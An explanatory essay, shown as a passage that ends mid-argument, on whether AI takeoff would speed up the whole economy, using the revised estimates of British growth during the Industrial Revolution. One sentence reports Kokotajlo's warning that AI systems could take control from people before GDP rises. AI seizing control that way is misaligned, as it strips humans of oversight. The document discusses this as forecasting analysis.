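# Whether breakthroughs in a few sectors produce fast economy-wide growth: the Industrial Revolution and AI takeoff

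## The question and the measures it depends on

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. Manufacturers moved cotton spinning out of cottages and into powered mills, ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke, and steam engines took over work that water, wind and muscle had done. Within a century, Britain's output per person was routinely rising from one decade to the next. But the famous inventions were confined to a few industries. In 1800 most people still worked in farming, building, sewing or domestic service, using methods their grandparents would have recognised. Economic historians have changed their minds about how much those few industries drove growth in the rest of the economy, and how quickly.

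Artificial intelligence raises the question again. AI systems have improved very fast at writing software and at some kinds of research, and the companies that develop them now use them to help build their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. If this loop runs fast and AI improves enormously at software and research, it is unclear whether the whole economy, including hospitals, farms and building sites, would speed up soon afterwards. The national accounts cannot settle this yet, because the productivity gains from AI so far are debatable and not large, according to the economist Jason Furman in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

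### Two kinds of takeoff

People who forecast AI use the word "takeoff" for two different events. A capability takeoff is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in what AI systems can do. An economic takeoff is a rapid, sustained rise in the growth rate of the whole economy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about capability. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom measured a takeoff by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. The economist William Nordhaus wrote about the economy, and described an "economic singularity" as a boundary past which advances in information technology make economic growth keep accelerating. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks twelve indicators of this singularity in *Tracking the economic singularity*.

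In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson uses separate measures for AI capability and economic growth. For capability, he counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. For the economy, he counts the years from when gross domestic product (GDP) grows by 5% in a year to when it grows by 20% in a year.

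AI could become vastly more capable while growth barely changed, because regulators might keep it out of medicine or law, or firms might distrust it. Davidson points out that if such obstacles took many decades to overcome, the economic takeoff would be slow however fast the capability takeoff had been. Physical inputs also limit growth. A house takes timber, land and machinery, and better planning can't replace them. In Davidson's growth model, GDP rises only about fourfold if the supply of cognitive labour grows without limit while machinery, buildings and technology stay as they are. That limit rises as the economy accumulates machines and better techniques. Even without that increase, the limit would allow growth of about 15% a year for ten years, which is faster than any advanced economy has grown over a decade.

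Computers are a historical example of the same gap. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that we each have about 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Growth in the United States has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, including the computer era. Daniel Kokotajlo warns in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI systems could become powerful enough to take control from people before GDP accelerates at all, so anyone who waits for growth to speed up may wait too long.

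The economy can also take off without a leap in what AI can do. Poorer countries have many times grown at double-digit rates by adopting techniques that richer countries already had. Economists call this catch-up growth, and it came up in the debate in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. Steady progress in AI could have a similar effect at the frontier. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI starts as a small part of the economy, so for years even quick growth in that part hardly affects the total. Total growth then jumps once AI's part becomes large, even without a sudden change in the technology. Davidson adds that businesses may adopt more advanced systems with less delay, so the economic change would take less time than the technical one.

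Separating advances in AI from their economic effects shows where forecasters disagree. Tom Cunningham, who compiled *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), attributed the disagreement mainly to differing views of how fast AI would improve. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and experienced forecasters how the economy would perform under three levels of AI capability in 2030. But they found that most of the disagreement among their experts was about the economic effects of highly capable AI.

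### Rostow's take-off

Economists used the term "take-off" long before AI researchers did. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, the economic historian W. W. Rostow (1960) sorted all societies into five stages. In the third and decisive stage, the take-off, the old obstacles to steady growth give way and growth becomes the normal condition. Rostow thought that within a decade or two, the structure of the economy and of society changes so much that a steady rate of growth can continue from then on. Investment might rise from about 5% of national income to 10% or more. He dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783, those of France and the United States to the decades before 1860, and Japan's to the last quarter of the nineteenth century.

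The mechanism starts when a few new industries expand quickly and their owners put a large part of the profits into new plant. The plants need workers and goods from other factories, and the workers need housing and services, so towns and neighbouring industries grow as well. Rostow (1959), in an article with the same title as the book, called the industries at the front "leading sectors" and credited their rapid expansion with keeping up the momentum of the whole economy. Rostow also made a revolution in agricultural productivity an essential condition of take-off, because a growing industrial population needs far more food. In Rostow's account, every leading sector eventually slows down, so growth lasts only if others take its place.

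Many AI forecasters make a similar argument today, with software in place of cotton. In Rostow's account, economies then settle into steady compound growth, whereas some forecasters expect AI to keep raising the growth rate.

Later research does not support Rostow's dates for Britain. Nicholas Crafts's 2021 review, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, found a gradual acceleration rather than a take-off. Growth in world output also rose over a long period. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Davidson turned this into a ratio between successive doubling times and applied it to David Roodman's historical data. The doubling time was 223 years in 1820, 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913, so it fell by a factor of between two and three each time. Davidson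 calls a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow, which puts the industrial era in between.

### Output, productivity and growth accounting

The apparent size of an acceleration depends on what one measures. Output here means GDP, the total value added by all industries. An industry's value added is its sales minus the energy, materials and services it buys from other industries. Subtracting those purchases avoids counting a bolt of cloth once at the mill and again as part of a coat. Output per person is GDP divided by population. The distinction matters for Britain after 1780, when the population was growing so fast that total output could rise without anyone becoming richer. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked.

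Labour productivity rises when workers get better machines, and also when people find better ways of using the machines they have. To separate the two, economists use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its handbook pages on the *Office of Productivity and Technology*, computes it for the United States with a method that Robert Solow published in 1957:

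growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

The shares are the fractions of total income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. They are the right weights if markets are competitive, so that each input earns what it adds to output, and if doubling all inputs doubles output. Neither condition holds perfectly. TFP is whatever the inputs leave unexplained. It includes new technology, but also better management, economies of scale, the movement of workers into more productive firms, and mistakes in the data. Charles Hulten, in *Total Factor Productivity*, therefore calls it "a measure of our ignorance".

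By the same arithmetic, labour productivity growth equals TFP growth, plus capital's share times the growth of capital per hour worked, plus a term for a more skilled workforce. So a boom in data centres can raise output per hour while TFP stays the same. But a forecast that AI will transform the economy usually requires TFP to rise, or machines to do so much of the work that the supply of human labour stops limiting output.

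Splitting growth up in this way is called growth accounting, and it works across industries as well as across inputs. Each industry's productivity growth is weighted by its sector share, the fraction of total value added that the industry produces. In a two-sector example, software produces 5% of output and its productivity grows by 10% a year, while everything else produces the other 95% and its productivity does not grow. With labour and capital unchanged, the whole economy grows by 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.5% a year. For software to add two percentage points a year, about as much as total growth in the United States today, its productivity would have to grow by 40% a year. If productivity in the rest of the economy grew by just 1% a year, that would add 0.95 points, nearly twice what software adds at 10%.

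That calculation holds only for a short while because it treats the 5% share as fixed. If software becomes much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that its share of spending grows, or so little more that its share shrinks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore averages the shares from each pair of neighbouring years and links the results into a chain, instead of fixing the weights at the start.

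### How easily one thing replaces another

Whether the share rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or product replaces another. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of the quantities they buy when the ratio of the prices changes by 1%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero. A shop with a million left shoes and ten right ones can sell only ten pairs, however cheap the left shoes are. Two brands of white sugar have a very high elasticity, because a small price cut on one brand moves most shoppers to it.

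An elasticity of one is the dividing line. There, a product that becomes cheaper keeps the same share of spending. Above one, its share grows. Below one, its share shrinks, and whatever remains scarce takes up more and more of the total. Economists often write this with a formula in which two things, X and Z, combine into output Y:

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *a* is the weight of X, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below one, and X^ρ shrinks towards zero as X becomes abundant, so output approaches a fixed multiple of Z. In the model behind *AI and explosive growth redux*, the research group Epoch AI sets ρ to −0.65 by default for the different tasks in the economy, which gives an elasticity of about 0.6. If X and Z start equal and carry equal weight, unlimited X then multiplies output by at most about 2.9. Davidson's fourfold ceiling is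 a limit of this kind. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the scarce, slowly improving tasks "weak links" and use them to explain why a growth explosion might arrive late.

### Explosive growth and the dispute over it

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level. That requires growth of more than 30%, about ten times today's rate. Measuring against the earlier peak excludes rebounds from wars or crashes. In growth models the term also covers growth whose rate keeps rising. Such rates are hard to picture, so Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years and then working out the annual rate. Becoming twice as rich means growth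 of 4.7% a year, and ten times as rich means 16.6%. At 30%, output doubles in under three years.

Some forecasters expect automated AI research to bring rates like these within years. In his essay "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that growth could reach 30% a year in the coming decade. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2025), takes as its starting point his claim that automating AI research is "enough" to set off the necessary feedback loops. Many growth economists expect such growth to take decades. Moll and Imas believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed forecast growth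 of 3.5% even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

Debate alone has done little to close the gap. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 forecasters with strong track records and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5% among the forecasters and 25% among the AI experts. The two groups then read each other's reasoning, with rewards for predicting the other side's answers. Afterward, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%.

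## How historians lowered their estimates of British growth

Britain kept no national accounts during the Industrial Revolution, and nobody recorded what blacksmiths or dressmakers produced. Historians have had to reconstruct national output from customs books, excise returns, parish registers and price lists. The first reconstructions showed a leap in growth much like Rostow's take-off. From 1982, economic historians corrected the weights and prices behind those figures, which removed most of the leap.

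### Hoffmann's missing industries

In the 1930s the German economist Walther Hoffmann compiled an index of British industrial output, published in English in 1955 as *British Industry, 1700–1950*. For each industry he took a physical measure of output, such as imports of raw cotton, and expressed it relative to a base year. He then averaged the industries, weighting each by its share of industrial value added. On this index, British industry grew by 3.8% a year from 1780 to 1801 and by 2.8% a year from 1801 to 1831.

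Many industries had left no usable records. Feinstein and Thomas (2001), in *A Plea for Errors*, worked back through Hoffmann's method and found that the industries he could measure made up only 43% of the total weight in 1780. He divided the other 57% among those industries in proportion to their size, which raised coal's weight from 6% of industrial output to 13.9%. In effect, he assumed that clothing, brick-making, glass and pottery grew as fast as the average of the industries with records. Cotton, Britain's fastest-growing industry, had good records, so its weight roughly doubled, as did iron's.

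An example with invented growth rates shows how much cotton's assumed share of industrial output matters. Suppose cotton output rises tenfold in thirty years while all other industrial output rises by half. If cotton starts at 6% of the total, an index that begins at 100 ends at 0.06 × 1,000 + 0.94 × 150 = 201, or growth of about 2.4% a year. If cotton starts at 12%, the index ends at 0.12 × 1,000 + 0.88 × 150 = 252, or about 3.1% a year. Measured growth is a third faster in the second case, though every mill and workshop produces the same amount in both. The true share may have been lower than 6%. David MacPherson estimated that cotton made up just under 2% of industrial output in 1783, excluding building, food and drink. At 2%, the index would end at 167, or 1.7% a year.

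Hoffmann revised his weights from one period to the next, but Wright (1956) explained in a footnote in *An Index of the Output of British Industry Since 1700* why this did not limit the error from sectors without annual data. Wright imagined an economy with two sectors that start at the same size. Sector A has annual data, and its output doubles every fifteen years. Sector B has none, and its output never changes. In thirty years, total output rises from 200 to 500, or to two and a half times its starting level. Under Hoffmann's procedure, the index follows A alone within each fifteen-year period. The compiler corrects A's weight at the end of the period, but then rescales the next period's figures to join up with the last ones, which cancels the correction. The index ends up four times as high as it began. Wright saw no easy alternative. Without data on B, a compiler can only assume that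 A represents the whole economy, and Wright called that assumption highly disputable in many cases.

### Deane and Cole's reliance on foreign trade

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole went further than Hoffmann by estimating the output of the whole economy in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962). A generation of historians worked from their figures. Knick Harley's review essay on the book, *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, examined in detail how they built their eighteenth-century index. It combined five series, for agriculture, export industries, home industries, rent and services, and government, with weights from about 1700. Deane and Cole had almost no direct evidence on farming and services, which together made up nearly three-quarters of the index, so they based the main trend for both on population growth. For the large exporting industries, they added the official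 customs values of imports and exports.

Deane and Cole's index accelerated twice, in the 1740s and again in the 1780s and 1790s. Harley pointed out that the first acceleration follows arithmetically from faster population growth and the second from faster growth in foreign trade. He therefore found their explanation of the accelerations by population and trade perilously close to circular. The index also did not fit their own data on particular industries. Textile output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index for manufacturing as a whole more than doubled.

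For the nineteenth century they had better sources. They estimated national income at each census year's prices from occupations, wages and income-tax assessments, then used a price index to adjust for price changes. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts later found that they had used an unsuitable index. An index that exaggerates how far prices fell makes growth look faster than it was, because the same money income seems to buy more goods.

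The error then carried over into estimates of productivity. In 1981 Charles Feinstein combined Deane and Cole's output figures with his own estimates of capital. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) gives the resulting growth in total factor productivity as 0.2% a year between 1761 and 1800 and 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830. On those numbers, productivity growth became about six times as fast within a generation.

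### Slower growth and a richer starting point

Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, built new indices of industrial output. For the unmeasured industries he used the midpoint of the growth rates of industries other than cotton and iron, instead of an average that included those two. He also found that Deane and Cole's textile index seemed to hold cotton at its 1801 weight, although cotton cloth became far cheaper afterwards. By 1841 cotton made up about three-quarters of that index, but its actual share of value added was about 40%. With these corrections, industrial output in the decades on either side of 1800 grew about a third more slowly than existing estimates showed.

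Harley also concluded from the same figures that industrial output in the middle of the eighteenth century was nearly twice as high as historians had assumed. Historians know roughly how large the economy was by the 1840s, because the census recorded occupations reasonably well after 1841 and the income tax returned in 1842, and they work backwards from there. Over seventy years, output grows 7.9 times at 3% a year and four times at 2%. If both paths finish at the same level, the slower one must have started about twice as high. In the cotton example above, a final output of 100 implies a starting output of 40 if cotton had a weight of 12%, and of 50 if it had 6%.

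The revision also changed historians' view of the country where the inventions appeared. Britain in 1760 was richer and more industrial than the old figures implied, so it needed less growth to reach its 1841 level. The revisers still relied on some of the older work. Harley wrote that his results and Crafts's depend fundamentally on Deane and Cole's estimates of money income in the middle of the nineteenth century.

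Crafts extended the revision to the whole economy in a 1985 book, *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution*. He replaced the price index and compiled new series for agriculture, industry and services. For agriculture, he dropped the assumption that each person always ate the same amount and estimated demand instead. For the early eighteenth century, he assumed that people whose income rose by 10% would buy about 7% more food. For later decades, he allowed for changes in food prices. He estimated that national output grew by 2.0% a year between 1801 and 1831, compared with the 2.7% Feinstein had used.

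*Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (Crafts and Harley, 1992) restated the case with slightly lower figures, and historians have since called it the Crafts-Harley view. The paper estimated that output grew 1.0% a year up to 1801 and 1.9% a year from then to 1831, with TFP growth of 0.1% and 0.35% over the same periods.

Some of the fall in TFP growth between the 1985 and 1992 versions came from a change of method rather than new evidence. In 1985 Crafts treated land as a separate input with 15% of income. In 1992 he and Harley counted only labour and capital, each with half of income. Capital grew faster than land, so giving it more weight left less growth to attribute to TFP. When Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth put land back in, the 1992 estimates of TFP growth rose to 0.19% and 0.50%.

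### A check from wages, rents and interest rates

Antràs and Voth wanted evidence that did not pass through the disputed output series. Antràs and Voth (2000), in *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*, used the fact that every pound of output is also a pound of somebody's income. If a country gets more output from the same inputs, then workers, landowners or owners of capital must receive the extra. TFP growth can therefore be calculated from what people earned, without any figures for the quantities they produced:

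growth of TFP = (capital's share × growth of the real cost of hiring capital) + (labour's share × growth of real wages) + (land's share × growth of real rents)

They took wages from Feinstein's series for 24 occupations and industries, which employed four-fifths of British workers in 1851, and rents from Gregory Clark's data on land that charities owned. They calculated the cost of hiring capital from the price of buildings and machinery, their rate of wear, and the yield on government bonds. For 1801–1831, the weighted sum of the growth rates is 0.35 × 0.83% + 0.5 × 0.34% + 0.15 × 0.20%, or 0.49% a year. For 1770–1801 it is 0.12%. Both figures are close to those of Crafts and Harley.

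The agreement is real evidence, because wages and rents come from different archives than cotton imports and beer duties. But it depends on choices that Antràs and Voth made, and they reported how other choices changed their results. Using a rival series for rents raised their estimate of TFP growth after 1801 to 0.73% a year. Using the returns that charities earned on their assets gave −0.31% before 1801 and 1.05% after. Adjusting for inflation with wholesale prices gave −0.70% and then 1.66%, which is higher than Feinstein's old estimate. They had reasons to prefer Feinstein's cost-of-living index, which covers more of what people bought. Still, TFP growth before 1801 was at most about a quarter of a per cent a year in all their variants, whereas their results for the next thirty years range widely.

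### What newer data changed

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, which estimates annual national output from the output of each sector. In 2019 Crafts redid the growth accounts using their series and a Bank of England dataset on capital and hours of work. The table compares successive estimates in per cent a year. The periods differ slightly between authors. Hoffmann's figures start in 1780, those of Antràs and Voth start in 1770, and the last period in Crafts's 2019 paper ends in 1856. Most of these authors measured output per worker or per hour worked, the closest match here to output per person.

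| Measure | Estimate | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | Hoffmann | 3.8 | 2.8 | – |
| Industrial output | Crafts, Harley and Jackson, from 1780 | about 1.9 | – | – |
| National output | Feinstein, from Deane and Cole | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| National output | Crafts's 1985 book | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| National output | Crafts and Harley | 1.0 | 1.9 | – |
| National output | Crafts (2019) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
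| Output per worker | Feinstein | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Output per worker | Crafts and Harley | 0.2 | 0.5 | – |
| Output per hour | Crafts (2019) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| TFP | Feinstein | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| TFP | Crafts's 1985 book | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| TFP | Crafts and Harley | 0.1 | 0.35 | – |
| TFP | Antràs and Voth | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| TFP | Crafts (2019) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The estimates for 1760–1800 hardly changed, except for industry. Almost all of the revision to national output and productivity is in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, where Broadberry's series is even lower than the Crafts-Harley figures. In the 2019 accounts, output growth rises from 0.7% a year in 1700–1760 to 0.85% in 1760–1780, 1.5% in 1780–1800, and 2.4% by the middle of the nineteenth century. TFP growth first exceeds 1% a year in 1856–1873, when it is 1.3%.

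Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, converted the growth rates into levels. Output per worker was only 16% higher in 1820 than in 1770, but it then rose faster and was 64% above the 1770 level by 1860. The slow start is more impressive given that population growth sped up from about 0.4% a year before 1770 to 1.1% a year over the next fifty years. Crafts's earlier work with Terence Mills implied that, in earlier times, so many extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, real wages rose by about 12%.

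Other research has dated the start of industrialisation earlier. Crafts (2014), in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, used new evidence on occupations showing that a much larger share of people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than historians in the 1980s had supposed. Industry therefore took on fewer new workers afterwards, so output per worker must have risen faster to produce the same total. Crafts concluded that labour productivity in industry had grown faster than he and Harley once thought, though still more slowly than earlier writers claimed. His estimate for the economy as a whole barely changed.

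Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025). They date the start of sustained productivity growth to around 1600, well over a century before the spinning machines. This supports the gradualists on one point, that the inventions of the 1760s and 1770s did not start growth in a stagnant country.

### How wide the margins are

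Feinstein and Thomas argued that nobody should publish a historical series without an estimate of its error, and they calculated one for Hoffmann's index. They gave each industry's output figures a margin of error of between 10% and 50%, and each weight a margin of up to 75%, then combined them. Errors in different industries partly cancel out, so the total is more reliable than its parts. For 1780–1801, this gave a range of 3.2% to 4.4% a year around Hoffmann's growth estimate of 3.8%. The range fell to between 1.2% and 2.5% when they recalculated the index using a growth rate for the unmeasured industries that was calculated without cotton, iron and steel. The two ranges do not overlap, so this one assumption accounts for much of the disagreement over industrial growth before 1801.

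The conclusion depends on how far one trusts the records. When Feinstein and Thomas widened every margin of error by half, the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant. They also found that Crafts, Harley and R. V. Jackson had all left out clothing, the largest of the unmeasured industries. Clothing clearly grew faster than industry as a whole, so their industrial growth rates may be too low, especially after 1801.

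Several historians have argued for faster growth on other grounds. Jackson gave fast-growing industries more weight and found that industrial growth picked up in the 1780s, and Crafts and Harley accepted his series as a possible reading of the data. Javier Cuenca Esteban used customs valuations of cotton goods to argue that cotton output, and therefore national output, grew much faster. Harley and Crafts disputed his prices, and most scholars sided with them. Maxine Berg, Pat Hudson and Peter Temin questioned whether technical change was confined to a few industries.

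Voth used witnesses' accounts from London and the north of England to estimate how long men worked, and found that hours rose considerably between 1760 and 1830. Longer hours raise output without raising output per hour, so accounting for them lowers estimates of productivity growth. Crafts noted that Voth's figures imply that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800, and he considered all estimates of hours in this period unreliable.

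Estimates of TFP growth also still depend on the method. For 1800–1830, Crafts calculated 0.19% a year in 2019 and 0.38% in 2020, from nearly identical growth in output and labour. Nearly all of the gap arose because he assigned 40% of income to capital in 2019, but 25% to capital and 15% to slow-growing land in 2020. When he used incomes instead of quantities, he got 0.54%. These estimates suggest that TFP grew by roughly 0.2% to 0.5% a year in those decades. Even the top of that range is less than half of Feinstein's 1.3%.

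The evidence that national output accelerated gradually is stronger. Crafts, Harley and Broadberry built their series in different ways, but none shows average growth above 2% a year between 1801 and 1831. The timing of the acceleration within industry and the size of the early productivity gains remain unsettled.

The old estimates still appear in arguments about AI. In his 2019 book *The Technology Trap*, Carl Benedikt Frey warned that AI might repeat a long period in which industrialists took most of the gains from machines. He cited a 46% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 and a 12% rise in real wages. Crafts recalculated the output figure from the same sources and got 39%, and Broadberry's data give 38%. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44% and real wages by 27%. Crafts concluded that the puzzle is why productivity grew so slowly, and that the period is not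 an example of fast labour-saving technology sharply cutting workers' share of income.

The revised figures are also a poor precedent for a sudden economic takeoff. Britain's output growth rose from 0.7% a year in the early eighteenth century to 2.4% in the middle of the nineteenth, a roughly 3.5-fold rise that took about a century. Forecasts of explosive growth from AI involve a tenfold rise in the growth rate, in some cases within a decade or so.

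## How much of the growth came from cotton, iron and a few other industries

The national totals do not show which industries became more productive, but in 1981 the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey worked this out for 1780 to 1860. For six "modernised" sectors, McCloskey estimated productivity growth from each industry's own records, multiplied it by the industry's weight in the economy and added up the results. McCloskey used a separate estimate for farming and attributed the rest of the national total to all other sectors.

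Crafts repeated the exercise in his 1985 book, and Harley did so in 1993. *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, by the economist Peter Temin (1997), opens its attack on the Crafts-Harley view with a table comparing all three accounts. The lecture slides *Recapping the Malthusian World* reproduce the table. The figures are percentage points of national productivity growth per year, and the last column gives each row's share of Harley's total.

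| Sector | McCloskey | Crafts | Harley | Share of Harley's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 24% |
| Worsteds (fine woollen cloth) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 9% |
| Woollens | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Iron | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Canals and railways | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 16% |
| Shipping | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 5% |
| *All six modernised sectors* | *0.52* | *0.52* | *0.34* | *62%* |
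| Agriculture | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 35% |
| All others | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 4% |
| **Total** | **1.19** | **0.71** | **0.55** | **100%** |

The six sectors supplied 44% of national productivity growth in McCloskey's estimate, 73% in Crafts's and 62% in Harley's. None of the three quite fits the popular picture of growth driven by cotton and iron. Farming is the largest single item in Harley's estimate, ahead of cotton. Canals, railways and ships together contributed more than cotton in the other two, but not in Harley's, which lowered the figure for shipping. Clark (2000), in *Too Much Revolution*, adds that the gains in transport came mainly from better organisation rather than new technology.

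### What cotton and iron added

Clark calculates productivity growth from prices and costs, much as Antràs and Voth did, and gets 2.5% a year for spinning and weaving of all kinds between 1760 and 1860. At that rate, cotton would need a weight of 7.2% to contribute 0.18 points (0.072 × 2.5% = 0.18%), and a weight of 5.2% to contribute Harley's 0.13.

These weights are averages over eighty years in which cotton grew from almost nothing into a major employer. All the textile trades employed 11% of workers in 1861. When cotton made up 1% of the economy, productivity growth of 2.5% in the mills added 0.025 points a year to the national rate, so most of cotton's contribution must have come late in the period. McCloskey's weights are also based on an industry's full sales, including the value of the raw cotton, which makes them larger than its share of value added.

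Imports of raw cotton were about 180 times as large in the 1850s as in the 1770s. Cotton added 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which over eighty years compounds to a rise of 11% to 15% in the productivity of the whole economy. That is a lot for a single industry, but far from enough to transform a country within a generation.

Iron added about 0.02 points in all three accounts, or less than 2% over the entire period. British pig iron output quadrupled between 1830 and 1853, and ironmasters seem to have improved their methods about as fast as the spinners did. Clark puts productivity growth in iron, steel, steam engines and railways at 2.7% a year, but those industries employed only 1.5% of workers in 1861. Multiplying the two gives 0.04 points. In this calculation, iron's contribution is the savings from making it more cheaply, while what engineers built with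 the cheaper metal counts towards other industries.

### The residual called "all others"

The entry just above the total is 0.55 in McCloskey's account and 0.07 in Crafts's. Crafts kept the industry estimates but replaced the national total, which McCloskey had taken from Deane and Cole, with his own lower one. He then subtracted the same 0.52 and 0.12. The revision added no new evidence about how hatters, potters or shopkeepers worked. The few industries with good records came to account for most of the productivity growth because the total was lower.

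The lower total also depended partly on an assumption about those same trades. To build his industrial index, which contributed to the revision, Harley had to assume a growth rate for industries without records, so the slow growth of those trades was to some degree assumed.

The residual is also very sensitive to the national total. It covers most of the economy, about 64% of employment in Clark's version of the table. Raising the national total by just 0.1 points a year would lift Harley's figure for "all others" from 0.02 to 0.12, almost level with cotton. The TFP estimates that Crafts published in 2019 are lower, averaging about 0.3% a year over 1780–1860. Subtracting Harley's 0.53 for the six sectors and farming leaves about −0.2 points a year for the rest of the economy. Bakers, builders and shopkeepers would then have been roughly a quarter less productive in 1860 than in 1780, which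 hardly anyone would defend. The subtraction mixes methods, because Crafts's 2019 accounts give capital a different share of income from the older ones. Even so, at least one of the estimates is probably wrong, and the gap between them is larger than cotton's contribution.

Farming shows how much the estimated share of growth from a few industries depends on the figure used for total growth. Clark calculated farm productivity from rents, wages, returns on capital and food prices, and found growth of 0.20% a year between 1760 and 1860, compared with 0.64% in the accounts built on Crafts and Harley's estimates. With a weight of about 25%, farming's contribution then drops from 0.16 points to 0.05. If the national total is left unchanged, the 0.11-point difference is added to "all others", and growth looks broad. Clark argues that the total must fall as well, because slower farm growth means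 that the whole economy grew more slowly. By his estimate, income per head rose by 31% over the century rather than 65%, and the textile industries stand out even more from the rest of the economy.

His farming estimate implies that farm output per person in England fell by more than half between 1700 and 1851. That is hard to reconcile with rising incomes, since people with more money bought more food. Clark partly answers this by noting that farms had also supplied wool, wood, flax and fodder, so food output per person need not have fallen as much.

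### Berg and Hudson on the uncounted trades

In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990, revised 1992), Berg and Hudson argued that the revisers had missed much of the change because their sources did not cover it. Crafts's sample of industries left out food processing, distilling, furniture, coachmaking, metal wares, chemicals and engineering. It was weighted towards finished goods, although much of the innovation was in raw and half-finished materials. He assumed that service output grew in line with population before 1801, and estimated it afterwards from rents, central government spending and the growth of the legal profession. His estimates did not directly include banks, shops, wholesalers or carriers.

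The weights are also uncertain. They are based on occupational tables that Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson drew up largely from burial records. Lindert warned that the figures for large groups could be off by as much as 60%, and called those for shoemakers and carpenters "little more than guesses".

Berg and Hudson also rejected the division between a modern sector and a traditional one. Cotton masters ran steam-powered spinning mills and sent the yarn to handweavers working at home. Woollen artisans in West Yorkshire pooled their money to build mills for some processes and did the rest in their own workshops. Peter Stubs of Warrington kept an inn, brewed beer and made files, which he strengthened with the carbon in the dregs of his beer barrels. Classifying his business under "food and drink" would miss this improvement in toolmaking.

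If such improvements raised productivity by 0.2% a year in 64% of the economy, they would add 0.13 percentage points to the national rate, the same as Harley's figure for cotton. A baker whose productivity grew at that pace would bake about 17% more bread per day after eighty years. Growth that slow would not show up in parish registers or excise returns, yet it could have mattered as much as the spinning machines. The argument therefore weakens the claim that the rest of the economy stood still.

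Berg and Hudson's argument does not show that unrecorded progress took place. The margins of error are wide enough that growth could have been slower than estimated as well as faster, and one of their own points implies slower productivity growth. They stress that growing numbers of women and children worked in manufacturing and that the records miss them. If so, labour grew faster than the accounts assume, and productivity grew more slowly. Antràs and Voth's estimates also weaken Berg and Hudson's case. They are based on wages, rents and the cost of capital, which unrecorded workshops cannot bias in the same way, and they are still close to the Crafts-Harley figures. Unrecorded progress is most likely to be found in new and better products. Small metal trades in Birmingham and Sheffield, for instance, substituted cheap alloys for precious metals, and neither output series nor price indices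 measure such changes well.

### Temin's test from foreign trade

Temin looked for evidence that did not depend on the missing records. He reasoned that if only a few British industries were improving, the country should have exported their products and bought its other manufactures abroad. The essay *The Book of T* goes through the model step by step. The model has two countries, Britain and everywhere else, and a single input, labour. Let *a* be the hours a British worker needs to make some good and *a\** the hours a foreign worker needs, and let *w* and *w\** be their wages. Britain can make the good more cheaply when

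a\*/a > w/w\*

so it exports the goods in which its advantage in productivity exceeds the gap in wages, and imports the rest.

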